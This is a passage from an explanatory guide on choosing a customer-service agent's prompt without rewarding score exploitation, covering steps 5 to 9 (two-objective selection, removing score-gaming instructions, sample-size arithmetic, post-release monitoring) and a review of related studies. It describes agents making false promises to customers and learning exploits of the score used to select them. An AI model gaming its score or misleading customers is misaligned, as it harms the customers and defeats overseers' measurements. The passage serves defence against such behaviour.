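5. **Limit the candidates.** Engineers and a language model draft 16 prompts. A program rejects drafts that break the output format or grant the agent new permissions. The company assigns about 500 chats to each remaining draft at random, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the agent solves 60% of problems.
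6. **Select on two objectives.** It compares the drafts on solved problems and false promises separately, and judges each by its larger weighted shortfall. If it has little confidence in both measures, it can draw at random from the top four drafts.
7. **Read the winner.** An engineer deletes any instruction that would raise the score without helping customers, then tests the edited prompt again, since the deletion may have changed other behavior.
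8. **Run the final test.** The company compares the old and new prompts on the chats it set aside. If false promises occur in 2% of chats under the old prompt, it needs about 1,140 chats per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.
9. **Monitor after release.** It gives the new prompt to a small share of customers first and restores the old one if false promises increase. People continue to review random chats, and the company doesn't use their verdicts to choose prompts, so it still has a measure that no search has optimized.

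Researchers have tested parts of this procedure together. In working systems, Wahi combined hidden test cases, limits on edits, fixed checks and unpassable cases, but had no comparison group that lacked these safeguards. Yu and colleagues combined separate objectives with tests on new tasks, and Srikanth and colleagues combined private scores with new benchmarks and a measure of exploitation.

The evidence for HedgeTune and for panels of evaluators comes from studies that selected a model's outputs or trained the model, not from studies that chose its prompts. The case for quantilizers is a mathematical proof. None of this work tested any part of the procedure on an agent known to have learned an exploit from the same score that the search would otherwise use.
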